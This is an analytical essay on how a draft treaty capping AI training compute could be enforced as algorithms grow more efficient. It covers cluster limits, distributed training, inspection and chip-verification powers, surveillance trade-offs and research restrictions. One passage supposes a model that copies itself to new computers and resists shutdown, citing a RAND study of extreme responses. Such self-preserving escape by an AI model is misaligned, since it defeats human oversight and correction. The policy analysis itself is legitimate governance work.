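A falling threshold and a growing stock of chips both add to the number of clusters that inspectors have to watch. A simple model shows how they combine. Suppose that the number of clusters with more than *c* chips is proportional to *c*^(−*a*), where *a* measures how quickly clusters become more common as they get smaller. If the cluster size that matters falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of clusters above it after *t* years is

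*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × *g*^(*at*)

This is a model and not a measurement. The survey data cannot supply *a*, because they leave out the small clusters.

Counts of trained models are a rough substitute. In mid-2025 there were 33 known models above 10²⁵ FLOP and at least 324 above 10²³. Cutting the threshold a hundredfold therefore raises the count about tenfold, which gives *a* ≈ 0.5. For 2023, Kumar and Manning report 4 notable models above 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 above 10²⁴ and 54 above 10²³, which gives about 0.57 over the same range. With *a* = 0.5, the number of clusters to watch grows 1.7-fold a year at *g* = 3, 4.5-fold at *g* = 20 and 7.7-fold at *g* = 60.

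The effect of the growing chip stock depends on where the new chips go. Suppose the stock grows 2.6-fold a year:

- If owners use the new chips to make every existing cluster 2.6 times bigger, more clusters pass any given size, and at *g* = 3 the count grows about 2.8-fold a year. After three years, it is 22 times higher.
- If the new chips go into additional clusters of the same sizes as before, the count grows about 4.5-fold a year, and after three years it is 91 times higher.

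The first case is closer to the truth at the top of the market, since Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year. It is unknown whether the same holds for university departments and small companies.

The number of clusters may not follow a power law. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, 5 new models were within about threefold of the largest one's compute, 11 were within tenfold and 17 were within thirtyfold. Each threefold step added about six models rather than multiplying the count. If all developers followed this pattern, a ceiling that fell threefold a year would bring in the developers of about six more models each year, and an agency could plan for that. But the data cover only notable models, which make up a shrinking share of the field at lower levels of compute. The whole field is probably closer to the power law, with a higher value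 of *a* than the model counts suggest.

### The 16-chip limit

Any cluster above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents must move to a facility that the owner's government has declared to the treaty authority. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same job. The limit applies to memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

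Few individuals own this much equipment, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, but many institutions do. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, so a university department could have to declare its machines or move them. Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if they are newer. In Epoch AI's cluster data, a chip of Nvidia's GB200 generation counts as about 2.5 H100s, so six of them would nearly reach it.

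Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training thresholds. An owner could break the approval rule in about a week without inspectors noticing, but breaking the ban would take two years.

The post-training limit is much easier to break, since 16 H100s reach it in 73 days. Anyone with a permitted cluster and a downloaded model could therefore exceed it on machines that no inspector visits.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 rather than a lower number partly because small clusters are so hard to find. Even 16 may be too low to enforce, as MIRI concedes in its commentary that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably. It adds that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it.

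That reassurance is weak because 16 chips use only about as much power as 20 homes, and a forbidden run on them looks much the same from outside as a permitted use. It also weakens as methods improve. At *g* = 3, the time needed to reach a given capability on such a cluster falls from 730 days when the treaty starts to 243 days after one year and 81 days after two. At *g* = 20, it falls to 36 days after one year. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on restricting research to keep small runs harmless.

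They suggest that the authority might have to halve the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, the size of a single standard server. This would double the time that any forbidden run takes, but better methods would cancel that gain within eight months even at *g* = 3. Inspectors would also have to find and register every cluster of between 8 and 16 chips, the hardest size range to search.

The draft asks governments only for a "reasonable effort" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice when someone assembles a large cluster from loose chips. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once governments have registered the clusters, but nobody can check this without a count of small owners.

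One alternative is to introduce the limit in stages. Owners would declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Agencies could then build up their ability to search as the targets shrank. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent, as it left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But owners of small clusters would have more time to hide them.

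### Training across many small sites

A limit on cluster size is based on the assumption that a large run needs many chips in one place. They need to be close together because, in ordinary training, they process different pieces of data and exchange results after every step, and a step may take only seconds. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, one full exchange is 140 gigabytes. That takes about 45 seconds over a 25-gigabit-per-second link and 19 minutes over a fast home connection, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

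Distributed training reduces the waiting by having sites exchange results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. If they do this every few hours instead of every few seconds, even slow links are good enough.

If clusters could be pooled without loss, eight clusters of 16 H100s, each within the limit, could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 100 days and would cost about $4 million to buy. In the same time, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 73 such clusters, and one of 10²⁶ about 725, which would be hard to organise in secret. Pooling eight clusters gives a developer the same advantage as nearly two years of efficiency gains at *g* = 3, so pooling and efficiency gains each make the other harder to control.

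There is little evidence on how far such training has scaled. *The Closing Window* notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on it, but gives no figure for the largest run so far. One paper it lists, by Zachary Charles and co-workers, concludes in its title that training with little communication "scales reliably and robustly". According to Barnett, a treaty would need extra rules if the techniques became good enough to train a dangerous model across permitted clusters.

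Companies have a commercial reason to keep improving these techniques. If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Pilz and colleagues expect that companies may split training runs among several locations to avoid needing that much power at one site. Those locations would be large data centres with fast connections between them, so successful runs there would not prove that anyone can train a strong model on scattered clusters of 16 chips. Still, methods that tolerate slower links between large sites would also help people who train on small ones.

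One proposed response is to limit the memory at each site. If every site has to hold a full copy of the model, its memory limits the size of model it can train. The parameters of the largest open models would take up about 1,000 of the 1,280 gigabytes that the draft allows, and training needs a good deal of extra memory for its working data. The present cap therefore already rules out training the largest models this way, and a lower cap would rule out smaller ones.

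However, running existing models, which the draft is meant to permit, also takes memory, so a cap low enough to stop most distributed training would also stop many owners from running large open models on their own machines. A developer could also get around the cap by dividing one copy of the model among several sites, though the sites would have to exchange data at every step. And if better methods let a smaller model reach the dangerous-capability level, a cap based on today's largest models would no longer help.

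The other main response is to permit only smaller clusters. With a limit of 8 H100-equivalents, the 10²⁴ FLOP run would take 15 sites instead of 8. More sites mean more traffic between them and more people who might report the project. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data transfers typical of distributed training, or intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly, but warns that a competent adversary might be able to disguise the traffic.

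## What powers would inspectors and governments need at each lower threshold?

Satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 chips by its size, heat and heavy electrical equipment, but they can't spot a few servers in a university basement. As a compute ceiling falls, governments learn less by watching from outside, so they have to make people declare their equipment, move it or hand it over.

Scher and colleagues assessed which methods would help a government find clusters of each size on its own territory. The table lists the methods they consider very useful and the time by which they expect a government to have registered the clusters. The first column shows roughly what a cluster of each size can train in 100 days.

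| Largest run in 100 days | Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Very useful search methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | Day 1 | Compulsory declarations, sales records, inspections, satellite images, interviews |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | Day 10 | Compulsory declarations, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | Day 100 | Compulsory declarations, inspections, interviews, payments for chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
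| 10²³ FLOP | 16 | Year 2 | Compulsory declarations, payments for chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 10²² FLOP | 1 | Never | None |

Declarations appear in every row but the last, but they reveal only owners who obey the law. Governments can find the others with records and photographs at the top of the table, but need police work further down.

### A few very large data centres

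At 10²⁶ FLOP, an authority needs to know which companies are training models, how much compute they use and what the finished models can do. It can get most of this by requiring AI developers and cloud companies to report it. President Biden's order made cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report clusters that had fast links between chips and could perform more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second (roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s).

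The computer scientist Samar Ansari reviews 20 technical checks in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and concludes from the order that officials can run such a reporting scheme. It is still unknown how well the scheme would work if companies lied.

Cloud companies already record how much chip time, power and network capacity each customer's work uses. Researchers have trained software on this kind of data to recognise AI training, and it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work, and it does worse when a customer spreads training over several providers. Auditors would have to visit the data centre to settle doubtful cases.

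Few people would notice these powers. Companies would lose some secrecy and their staff would have to answer inspectors' questions, as already happens in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present.

Reports would not satisfy two rival governments, because each would suspect the other of hiding data centres. But at this scale they can check on each other from a distance. Scher and colleagues suggest looking for sites that use unusually large amounts of power and then visiting them. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, for example, to make sure nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

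### Registers and supervised sites

A ceiling between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP covers clusters of about 100 to 1,000 chips, and the authority can no longer assume it knows where they all are. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives each government 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and send the authority a register. The register must list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments must update it every 90 days.

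Nobody may move registered chips, even within one country, until the government has given 14 days' notice and the authority has approved the move. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction, since someone might repair them.

The draft would also require chip manufacturers and distributors to hand over several years of sales records so that officials could compare them with owners' declarations. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to the data centre, and a factory whose output they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Its council could cap yearly production so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the treaty.

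Monitoring production is easier than searching for chips already sold, because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make those chips.

Large data centres could stay where they are, with added cameras and security. Scher and colleagues want clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents moved into shared, supervised sites. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would have to be able to reach each site easily, for example within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the authority could order it to merge some.

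### Checking what the chips are doing

A register shows where chips are, but not whether they are training a forbidden model. The draft allows inspectors to stay on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Data-centre operators would declare the jobs they run, and the authority could rerun some of them to check the declarations.

It could also limit the speed of the links between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much more traffic between chips than inference does, so slow links would let owners run existing models but make large training runs impractical. Better distributed training methods would make this limit less effective.

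If the authority still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett calls this a last resort, because it removes the economic benefit of the AI that people already use.

Inspections of permitted training would be more intrusive. For any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must show the authority all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the authority can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model looks dangerous. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from the site, but a company would still reveal its most valuable secrets to officials from a rival country.

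Better hardware could make supervision less intrusive, but most of it isn't ready. Ansari considers inspections, coarse power monitoring and the use of cloud records possible now. Chip registers and simple location checks need more engineering, but not basic research. In a location check, the chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server. One study estimates that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

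The checks a treaty needs most are among the least developed. They include tamper-resistant FLOP counters inside the chip, cryptographic records that prove how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip when its licence expires. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to deploy it widely. Over those 5.5 to 8 years, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall 420- to 6,600-fold at *g* = 3. The authority would then need to watch much smaller clusters than it had planned for when it ordered the hardware.

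Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They think that, after two to five years of development, engineers could add secure controls to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

No chip can withstand every attack by an owner with a national laboratory, but Ansari argues that it doesn't have to. It is enough if cheating costs companies and criminal groups more than complying, and if cheating by states leaves traces that inspectors can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons, relies on this kind of detection. It has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras in place at nuclear facilities.

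Military data centres are the hardest case at this level. The draft allows less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites and more automated checks. But a government would probably put a secret project in a military site, where detecting it would depend on the least mature verification technology.

Countries could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20 of these a year in any one country. The council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to keep using their own intelligence agencies, and the authority would share everything it learns with them.

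The draft would let the council disable chips remotely when it can't verify compliance. A hospital or bank in a third country could then depend on chips that Washington and Beijing could jointly turn off. Ansari expects many states to find remote disablement unacceptable. Systems that would require several independent governments to agree to a shutdown exist only as concepts.

### Small clusters in universities and firms

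At a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, many of the machines' owners are universities and ordinary firms, which may have no interest in building advanced AI. They would have to declare the machines and, above the cluster limit, move them to a supervised site.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, provided it pays fair compensation. It could also buy the chips or subsidise electricity for owners who agree to move them. They think such payments could bring many of the chips under supervision and spare many owners a forced seizure.

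Finding owners who do not come forward takes more intrusive powers. Sales records help less because someone may have resold or smuggled the chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They propose that officials watch repair shops and smuggling networks, and pose as buyers or sellers. They consider inspections only somewhat useful against clusters of 16 chips, presumably because an inspector must know which of many ordinary buildings to enter. To search more buildings, governments would need the right to enter laboratories and offices on weaker evidence.

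The treaty's 120-day deadline for finding every cluster above the limit is too short, since Scher and colleagues expect it to take up to two years to find those with between 16 and 100 chips. If the compute needed for a dangerous model kept falling threefold a year, it would be nine times lower by the end of a two-year search. If a limit of 16 chips had been just low enough at the start, the authority would then need to look for clusters of about two chips.

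Lower thresholds would also require permission for harmless work. If the authority lowered the draft's approval level from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP to keep pace with two years of progress at *g* = 3, a student would need American and Chinese approval to use one H100 for 12 days. Ansari cites a study which found that simply lowering thresholds to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many innocent academic and business projects.

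The authority would also depend more on whistleblowers. Under the draft, governments must protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum. Confidentiality agreements can't stop anyone from reporting a violation. Scher and colleagues left out financial rewards, which some might see as paying citizens to betray their own country.

Lower thresholds also make it harder to use force without harming bystanders. If a state is building superintelligence and won't stop, the draft permits sanctions, then sabotage or seizure of its chips, and military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues expect that other countries could shut down large data centres without much harm to people nearby. That is much less plausible for a cluster in an office block or on a university campus.

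### Computers in homes

At 10²² FLOP and below, the relevant chips include single accelerators and eventually consumer graphics cards. To enforce a ban at this level, a government would need to know who owned every powerful card and what each was computing. It could register all buyers, build reporting software into the cards, and search the homes of people it suspected.

Scher and colleagues list no method as even somewhat useful for finding a single chip. Manufacturers could add tracking through a software update, but owners could decline it. Bundling it with essential security fixes would persuade some owners to accept it. New graphics cards could have stronger controls built in, but most homes would get them only as people replaced their old computers. Monitoring would also expose private activity, since people use the same cards for games, video and personal files.

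The MIRI group presents this as the result of letting training methods improve without limit, and as a reason to restrict the research that improves them. The group does not propose doing it.

### When someone trains a dangerous model anyway

If someone trains a dangerous model despite the ceiling, governments need different and much wider powers, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but anyone with the finished model can run it on a few.

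Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, since its owner couldn't prove to a rival government that no copy was left. Even the largest openly available models fit on an ordinary portable drive. During training, developers spread copies of the model across many chips and regularly save others as backups. Even complete, tamper-proof logs wouldn't rule out that someone might have extracted a copy directly from the hardware, which the developer could do more easily than an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

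Governments would have to control inference. They could either look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or allow chips to run only approved models.

To find forbidden work, people or software must examine what users ask a model and what it answers. AI companies already screen for biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how complete their screening is. AI research would be harder to detect because much of it resembles ordinary programming. Enforcing a list of approved models would reveal less about users, but it requires proof of what each chip is running, and Ansari thinks the hardware for this still needs research. No one has yet worked out a comprehensive scheme for governing inference.

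The exemption for small clusters would also have to end, because the 16-chip clusters that the draft leaves unsupervised are big enough to run the largest open models. Even a treaty with a ceiling as high as 10²⁶ FLOP would suddenly need powers over universities and small firms, without the two years that MIRI allows for finding their machines.

This could happen before any model is able to cause a catastrophe by itself. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a more harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously meet the first condition. That judgement needs revisiting, since by December 2026 Anthropic expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of its research. If a current model already meets Barnett's definition, a treaty would have to control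 inference from the start.

Control becomes even harder once the model leaves its developer. If thousands of people have downloaded it, governments can't realistically get it back. If only a small group has it, governments might stop it spreading, but they couldn't be sure no one had made another copy.

A model that could copy itself to new computers and resist shutdown would be worse. A RAND study explored extreme responses, including disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and shutting down the global internet. Barnett thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

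### When anyone can cause a catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government might ban research in nuclear physics, but it couldn't explain why without spreading the secret, and some of the students shut out of the field would work it out.

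In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after the first cities were destroyed, states would seize glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes, monitor people's devices constantly and perhaps execute offenders on the spot. In his pessimistic scenario, societies would collapse into nuclear civil wars.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

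Today's world is vulnerable because states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing harm, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Protecting the world against every discovery that could lead to such destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would need to be in place before the discovery.

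If anyone could train a catastrophic model on a home computer, graphics cards would be like the glass in Bostrom's story. The comparison is weaker while training still takes thousands of chips. Advanced chips come from a few factories and governments can still influence who buys them, whereas glass and batteries were already widely available in 1933.

Bostrom recommends measures of this limited kind in biology. Governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Renting chips to small buyers through the cloud instead of selling them applies the same approach to AI, but it stops helping once ordinary computers are powerful enough.

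Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The Next Web (2019) lists his four possible ways to stabilise such a world: restricting technology, reducing the number of people with dangerous motives, very effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. A treaty with a falling compute ceiling would combine technology restrictions, preventive policing and global governance.

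Critics disagree about how strongly Bostrom's argument supports surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks what its author calls a panopticon proposal. In reply to a reader, the author conceded that Bostrom gives a reason in favour of surveillance and doesn't claim that it outweighs every objection. Bostrom himself says that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true.

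*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another essay on the forum, disputes his premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we needn't assume technology will keep developing. The first point is weaker for AI than for bombs. MIRI mainly fears that a developer will lose control of a model, which takes overconfidence rather than malice. The second point is why a treaty might restrict research.

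The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. He proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of those who want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the number of dangerous people stays the same as policing grows.

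Ćirković would prefer to identify dangerous technologies before anyone develops them, so that governments could restrict those technologies and leave people alone. This would be difficult for AI because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### Would the treaty lead to authoritarian rule?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty. The treaty would put AI infrastructure in fewer places, let officials monitor training and require them to keep track of researchers. A repressive government could use the chip register to cut off its opponents. Even in a democracy, established AI companies might influence the rules to keep out competitors, or officials might use the rules against academic and open-source work. Ansari sees these tensions as structural and not removable by better engineering.

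Scher and colleagues reply that the world is heading for something worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. Stopping the development of superintelligence would give governments time to create institutions that could prevent this.

They also point out that many of the powers already exist. The American government conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. If a treaty added new powers, several countries could share control of them, and the law could define them narrowly and require officials to be open about how they used them.

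The comparison favours the treaty if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and nothing less intrusive would prevent it. If superintelligence is several decades away, the treaty would introduce the new powers now to avoid a danger that governments might have time to handle in other ways. The precedents are also less reassuring than they seem, because nuclear inspectors visit licensed plants whose operators chose to enter a regulated industry, while a university that bought ordinary servers did not.

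The reply also defends the treaty with its initial limit of 16 chips. A narrow mandate protects people only while it stays narrow, and this one has to widen as training methods improve. Someone who accepts inspections of data centres hasn't accepted searches of homes, but a series of small reductions in the limit could lead from one to the other. At each step, officials could correctly argue that the old limit no longer prevented the danger everyone had agreed to prevent.

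International control is a weak check on this. The United States and China can together lower the cluster limit or amend the treaty without other countries' consent, and China is a one-party state. Their vetoes protect each government's interests but not necessarily those of its citizens.

Justifying a lower limit publicly would also be difficult, because the authority might have to reveal a new training method that makes small clusters dangerous, which would help people misuse it. Bostrom's imaginary government faces the same problem when it bans physics. The draft lets the authority publish detailed results if its head thinks this may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction, but it gives the public no right to see the evidence. Without that evidence, citizens would have to trust officials that wider searches were needed.

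The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, such as years of success in making AI safe, but leave the details open. Review conferences every three years could discuss whether the powers had grown too broad, but only the council could change the treaty's text.

Governments could add court approval for each search, powers that expire unless legislators renew them, and a minimum cluster size below which inspectors may never search. The draft has no such minimum, even though Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor consumer computers. A permanent minimum would protect people's homes. But if clusters too small to inspect could train a dangerous model, governments would have to abandon the minimum or accept that the ceiling no longer worked.

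## Could a treaty slow the efficiency gains themselves?

The enforcement burden grows only while algorithmic efficiency improves, and a treaty might slow that improvement. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a treaty could limit the chips, the research, or both. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, a danger ceiling would take about 11 years to fall a hundredfold, rather than about four.

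### How much compute a discovery takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked whether limits on compute would be enough to slow efficiency gains. Barnett identified 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, and in the earlier models they grew out of. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to add up the compute for every model its researchers had trained and to record the speed of their hardware.

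Five of the 36 show the range:

| Innovation | What it does | Compute for all the paper's experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Architecture of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the network stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 51 |
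| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the transformer's main operation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.6 |

One H100 running at about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second could repeat all the transformer experiments in 11 hours. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let anyone own 16 of these chips without supervision.

Barnett then considered what would have happened if governments had capped each project's compute before any of this work began. Researchers could still have made about half of the innovations if the cap had been the compute that trained GPT-2, on the order of 10²¹ FLOP, or if it had been 8 H100s. Barnett thinks these figures exaggerate the effect of a cap, because researchers could have planned their experiments more carefully or run their chips for longer.

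The draft treaty is looser than either cap in one respect, because it limits each training run separately, while Barnett's FLOP cap covers all of a project's experiments together. A researcher with 16 H100s could run hundreds of small experiments a year, each far below the level that needs approval.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result. Some of them needed many chips for a short time. A limit on cluster size would hinder that kind of work more than a limit on FLOP would.

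Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the FLOP used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed rose about 2.1-fold a year. If both trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a limit of 16 chips would exclude most such innovations. But the trend may reflect how much compute researchers have more than how much they need, since people with faster hardware used more compute in Barnett's data.

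### What the sample leaves out

Barnett counted only innovations that ended up in two successful models. This tests usefulness better than counting citations does, but it also means that every entry is a success. A paper reports the experiments that worked, and perhaps a few that didn't, while the laboratory may have used far more compute on ideas it abandoned. Barnett calls the totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on the compute they needed.

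Barnett also left out much of the later work showing that an innovation still helped in large models. Closed companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their best methods, and their experiments may be much larger than published ones. These omissions make research appear to need less compute than it does.

Leaving out post-training has the opposite effect. In 2025, post-training took much less compute than pre-training, so experiments on it probably took less compute too. A cap set with pre-training in mind might not have prevented the roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning models.

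The sample counts each innovation equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. The transformer matters more than all the others in the table, and it took among the least compute to develop. DeepSeek's developers also often cited their own company's work, which accounts for 5 of the 17 innovations from DeepSeek-V3.

Barnett helped write MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts research as well as compute, so the finding supports MIRI's policy. Barnett warns against concluding from the finding that nobody can manage algorithmic progress, and recommends combining compute caps with legal measures.

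### Gains that appear only at scale

Like the transformer, many other methods help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run 4 times as efficient. If the multiplier grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 1.8 at 10²² FLOP and 3.1 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

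With these numbers, a researcher who has only 10²⁰ FLOP sees a 10% gain, which is easy to mistake for noise, and may drop the idea. A developer who learns of the method anyway but is allowed to train with only 10²² FLOP gets less than half the benefit available at 10²⁵. Limits on compute can therefore slow both the discovery of better methods and their use.

Gundlach and colleagues found signs of this in the history of language models. Earlier research had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. At small scale, they could account for a gain of only about 76-fold, even after adding published estimates for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts. When they extrapolated to training runs of 2023 size, the gain they could account for rose to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the move to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between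 parameters and data, two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

The second change shows how small experiments can mislead researchers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and co-workers advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. Two years later, Google DeepMind researchers showed that developers should increase parameters and data equally. Other researchers traced the earlier error partly to the small models in the 2020 experiments. Correcting it improved efficiency about 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 models.

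Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought a developer training at 10¹⁶ FLOP only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Their biggest transformer had about 29 million parameters, so they extrapolated to reach the large figures. Modest changes in the fitted curves would change the totals. They also ran no experiments on data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of recent gains. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but its inventors saw it clearly at small scale, using less than a tenth of an H100.

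### If experiments stop growing

Parker Whitfill and two co-workers give a formula for the link between compute and discovery in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as *A* rises. While *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95.

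If compute growth halves, algorithmic progress therefore halves too, and so does growth in time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. When Whitfill and co-workers added human researchers as a second input and assumed hiring continued at its usual pace, time-horizon growth fell by about 45% instead of 50%.

A treaty might stop *E* from growing at all. In that case the formula gives

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ × (1 + β*rt*)^(1/β)

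where *r* is the growth rate at the moment of the freeze. Suppose efficiency was tripling each year, so that *r* is 1.1. With β = 1, efficiency would rise 12-fold over the next decade. With β = 0.5, it would rise 42-fold. At the old rate it would have risen 59,000-fold. Progress never stops, but each gain takes longer than the last.

If this is right, a freeze on research compute would solve most of the treaty's problem, but the result assumes that experiments, not researchers' time, limit progress. Whitfill and co-workers chose that assumption partly for simplicity and acknowledge that it is contestable. Their experimental check, on two families of open models, tests how time horizon rises with training compute, not how research depends on experiments.

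Davidson expects a freeze to matter much less. In another invented example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain from better methods appears to be 3.3-fold. Part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger, so Davidson suggests also testing the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

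Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so scale would distort the measured rate only slightly. Davidson's essay is about whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips, but the reasoning also applies to a treaty. In the example, progress continues at about three-quarters of its former speed.

Gundlach and colleagues' results are compatible with Davidson's because the two cover very different periods. Gundlach and colleagues cover 2012 to 2023, when training runs grew enormously and older methods fell far behind. Davidson looks at the time between one model and the next, when older methods have little time to fall behind. A treaty that held training runs at their present size would at first resemble Davidson's case.

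The draft treaty is much stricter than a freeze, because its compute limits are far below what leading companies use today. Nobody has measured how fast training methods improve under such conditions. Barnett's sample suggests that discoveries that need little compute would continue, and the evidence on scale suggests that they would bring smaller gains. Compute limits would probably lower *g*, but a treaty authority could not rely on them to keep it close to 1.

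### Making the research illegal

Scher and colleagues therefore add research restrictions, legal limits on work that would make AI more capable or its training more efficient. They argue that AI improves through more compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one lets capabilities keep rising through the other. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the minimum size of cluster that inspectors must watch from falling threefold a year until it includes home computers.

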